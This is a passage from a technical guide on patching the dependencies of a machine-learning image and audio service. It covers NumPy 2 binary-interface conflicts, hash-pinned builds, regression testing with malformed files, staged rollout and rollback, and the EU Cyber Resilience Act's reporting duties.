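NumPy 2.0, released in June 2024, caused conflicts that pip often couldn't detect. It changed the binary interface, which compiled packages use to find NumPy's data in memory. When a compiler builds these packages, it replaces the names of NumPy's internal fields with fixed positions.

Suppose NumPy 1 stores the size of an array element at byte 32 of a structure, and NumPy 2 moves the size to byte 40 and puts another number at byte 32. A package compiled for NumPy 1 still reads byte 32 as the size. If it used that number to decide how much memory to reserve, it could write out of bounds while handling a valid photograph. NumPy normally detects the mismatch and won't work with the old package, so the service usually fails to start.

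The problem arises because a package's metadata might require only `numpy>=1.21`, which permits NumPy 2 even if the maintainers compiled the package for NumPy 1. In *manylinux*, molhamfetnah proposes raising opencv-python's minimum to NumPy 2.0.2 for Python 3.9 to 3.12, with higher minimums for later versions of Python. With this change, pip would not install opencv-python alongside a package that requires `numpy<2`. This is an improvement because the build fails on a developer's machine instead of the service failing for users.

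But a version limit can also block a security fix. Suppose the package that loads the bird model requires `numpy<2`, and the repaired sound decoder is available only in a package that requires NumPy 2. The team can't install both in one Python environment. If the decoder already runs in its own process, the team can give that process a separate environment with NumPy 2. The two processes exchange only plain bytes of a fixed length, so their NumPy versions don't have to match.

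### Exact versions and a fresh image

The update itself should start from a requirements file that names one exact version and one checksum, or hash, for each package file:

```
pillow==13.0.0 \
    --hash=sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
```

These two commands install the packages and build the image:

```
pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
docker build --pull --no-cache -t birds:2026-12-05 .
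```

The first command belongs in the image's build file. With `--require-hashes`, pip stops if any package, including a transitive dependency, lacks an exact version or a hash, or if a downloaded file doesn't match its hash. The team then knows that the image it tested and the image it deploys contain the same files. The second command ignores layers saved from earlier builds. A saved image may also be why opencv-python shipped an old version of FFmpeg.

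A hash check confirms that a file is the one the maintainers published, but it doesn't show what is inside, so the OpenCV package with the outdated FFmpeg would pass. The team therefore has to make a new SBOM after each build, including the search for bundled libraries, and compare it with the old one. If the team meant to update one decoder and the comparison shows 14 changed packages, it should find out why before testing. If something broke, it would also be hard to tell which of the 14 changes caused it.

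The image doesn't contain drivers, so the team should update them separately and check that the new image starts on every driver version in use. An image that works on the test machine may need a newer driver than the oldest production machine has.

### A regression set with valid and malformed files

A regression set is a collection of inputs with known results, which the team runs before and after every update. The valid half might hold 500 photographs and 200 recordings, picked at random from real uploads whose owners agreed to this use. For each file, the team saves all of the current version's scores, because scores can change slightly without changing the top label.

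The new scores will rarely match the old ones exactly. A new JPEG decoder may round some pixels differently, and a new GPU library may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round after every step. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, since the 1 disappears in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

The comparison therefore needs a tolerance. The team can find a suitable one by running the current version several times, on each type of machine it uses, and seeing how much the scores vary. Suppose it settles on 0.001 for scores between 0 and 1:

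```python
assert np.isfinite(new_scores).all()
assert np.abs(new_scores - old_scores).max() <= 0.001
```

If no score moves by more than 0.001, the label can change only when the scores of the top two species were already within 0.002 of each other. A larger change in any score needs an explanation, even if every label stays the same.

If an update changes the label for a fraction *p* of photographs, the chance that 500 random photographs all keep their labels is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. Passing the test therefore makes it unlikely that the update affects more than about six photographs in a thousand, but it doesn't rule out rarer changes.

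The malformed half should include every file that made a decoder fail during fuzzing, as well as simple cases such as an empty recording, a one-pixel picture, half a JPEG and a tiny file that declares enormous dimensions. The service has to reject each one with its own error message, within its time and memory limits, and then answer an ordinary request correctly.

Testing an update with valid files won't show whether it has removed a check. When PyTorch 2.8.0 dropped its check on sparse tensors loaded from files, only a test with a malformed tensor would have exposed the change. If a new version accepts a file that the old one rejected, the team should read the release notes and the code before going further, because the new version may handle damaged files better or may have lost a safeguard. The team should run tests with malformed files on an isolated machine with AddressSanitizer turned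 on.

The regression set can also expose an incomplete fix, like the first of vLLM's three repairs to its sparse-tensor code. Library developers often add a test for the flaw with their repair, and the team can run it on both versions in isolation. The old version should fail the test and the new one should pass. If both pass, the test may not reach the flaw in this build, so the result doesn't show that the update fixed anything. Some fixes reject valid input, as NumPy's first repair to `pad` did, and the valid inputs in the regression set can catch those.

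### One replica first

Even a good regression set misses some inputs that real users send, so the team should first deploy the new image to one of the eight replicas. They can then compare it with the other seven on crashes, rejected uploads, memory use, waiting times and how often the model predicts each species.

The rarer the failure the team wants to catch, the longer it needs to wait. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, it needs about 3 ÷ *p* requests, where *p* is the share of requests that fail. If one replica gets 2.5 of the service's 20 requests per second, a failure that affects one request in 1,000 will probably appear within 20 minutes, but one that affects one in 100,000 could take 33 hours.

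During those 33 hours, seven replicas still have the flaw. For an urgent fix, the team might wait 20 minutes, extend the update to three replicas, and finish the same day. If it can block the affected format, it can wait longer. The team should update replicas one at a time, because at 80% load the service can spare only one. Each replica takes four minutes to load the model, so updating all eight takes at least 32 minutes.

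The team should decide before an update what will trigger a rollback, such as any new kind of crash or a doubling of rejected uploads. To roll back, the team starts the previous image, which it has to keep together with its model file and settings. This takes four minutes if only one replica has changed. It may not work at all if the new version has converted saved data to a format the old version can't read, so the team should practise rolling back on a test copy. A rollback also restores the flaw that the update fixed, so the team needs a temporary protection ready.

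### When there is no fix, or no usable one

Turning off the affected format or feature is usually the fastest measure. The bird service loses little by rejecting TIFFs, but it can't reject JPEGs, so a flaw in the JPEG decoder requires one of the other measures.

If the service doesn't need the flawed library, the team can remove it, as Unstructured did with FFmpeg. Unstructured's build file installs the ordinary packages, then replaces every variant of OpenCV with a build that lacks FFmpeg. The developers checked the result by running a text-recognition model on a real document image. The replacement has to come last, since a later installation step could bring back the ordinary package. The team also has to rebuild OpenCV whenever somebody finds a flaw in the rest of it.

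A team can also apply only the fix to the version it already uses, as Li did when copying OpenCV's unreleased change. This keeps the update small, but someone has to understand the code well enough to know that the fix doesn't depend on other recent changes. A scanner will also keep reporting the old version number, so the team needs a VEX statement with supporting evidence.

Going back to a version from before a flaw existed can expose the deployment to older flaws. For example, an operator who went back to a llama.cpp build from before the RPC server's critical flaw could have ended up with the older grammar flaw.

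If none of this is possible, the flawed decoder has to run in isolation, with no network access and a fresh process for each file. Whatever the team chooses, it should record who will check for a proper fix and when, because temporary measures are easy to forget.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

In the European Union, some of this work is becoming a legal duty. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market. It puts most duties on the manufacturer, which is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even if it is free.

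The EU Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover a website that identifies birds. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, the Act doesn't cover remote software that people use only through a browser, unless it supports the functions of a product. An installed phone app is a product. The software on the team's server may count as part of that product if the team developed it and the app can't identify a bird without the server.

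One main duty already applies in December 2026. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
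| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within a month |

Reports go through a single online platform to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The duty covers products that were on the market before the Act, and it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product.

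A manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party library only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. If attackers use a flaw in an image library against web browsers, and the bird app contains the same library, the team has to report the flaw only if there is reliable evidence of an attack on the app. However, a deliberate crash could require a report as a severe incident, because the Act's definition includes harm to the availability of important functions. Reading medical scans is surely important enough to qualify, but it's debatable whether naming birds is.

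The other duties on components start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

- take due care when they choose third-party components, including free open-source ones;
- report a flaw they find in a component to its maintainers, fix it in their own product, and share any repair they write;
- keep an SBOM that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies";
- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and test them regularly;
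- supply security updates without delay, separately from new features where that is technically feasible.

The minimum SBOM the law requires is less detailed than the one a media service needs. A list that includes Pillow but not its bundled copy of libwebp would appear to meet the SBOM requirement, yet a known, exploitable flaw in that copy would still breach the rule on vulnerabilities. A team that lists only what the law requires could therefore miss flaws it has to fix.

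Manufacturers must normally support a product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. Few machine learning libraries get security fixes for one version for that long, so a manufacturer will have to keep upgrading or repair old versions itself. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 come under these other duties only if they are substantially modified after that. Ordinary security updates usually don't count as substantial modifications, but an update can if it adds risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for instance by opening a new external interface. A team that moves its app's image decoding to a new online service should check whether the change counts before releasing it.
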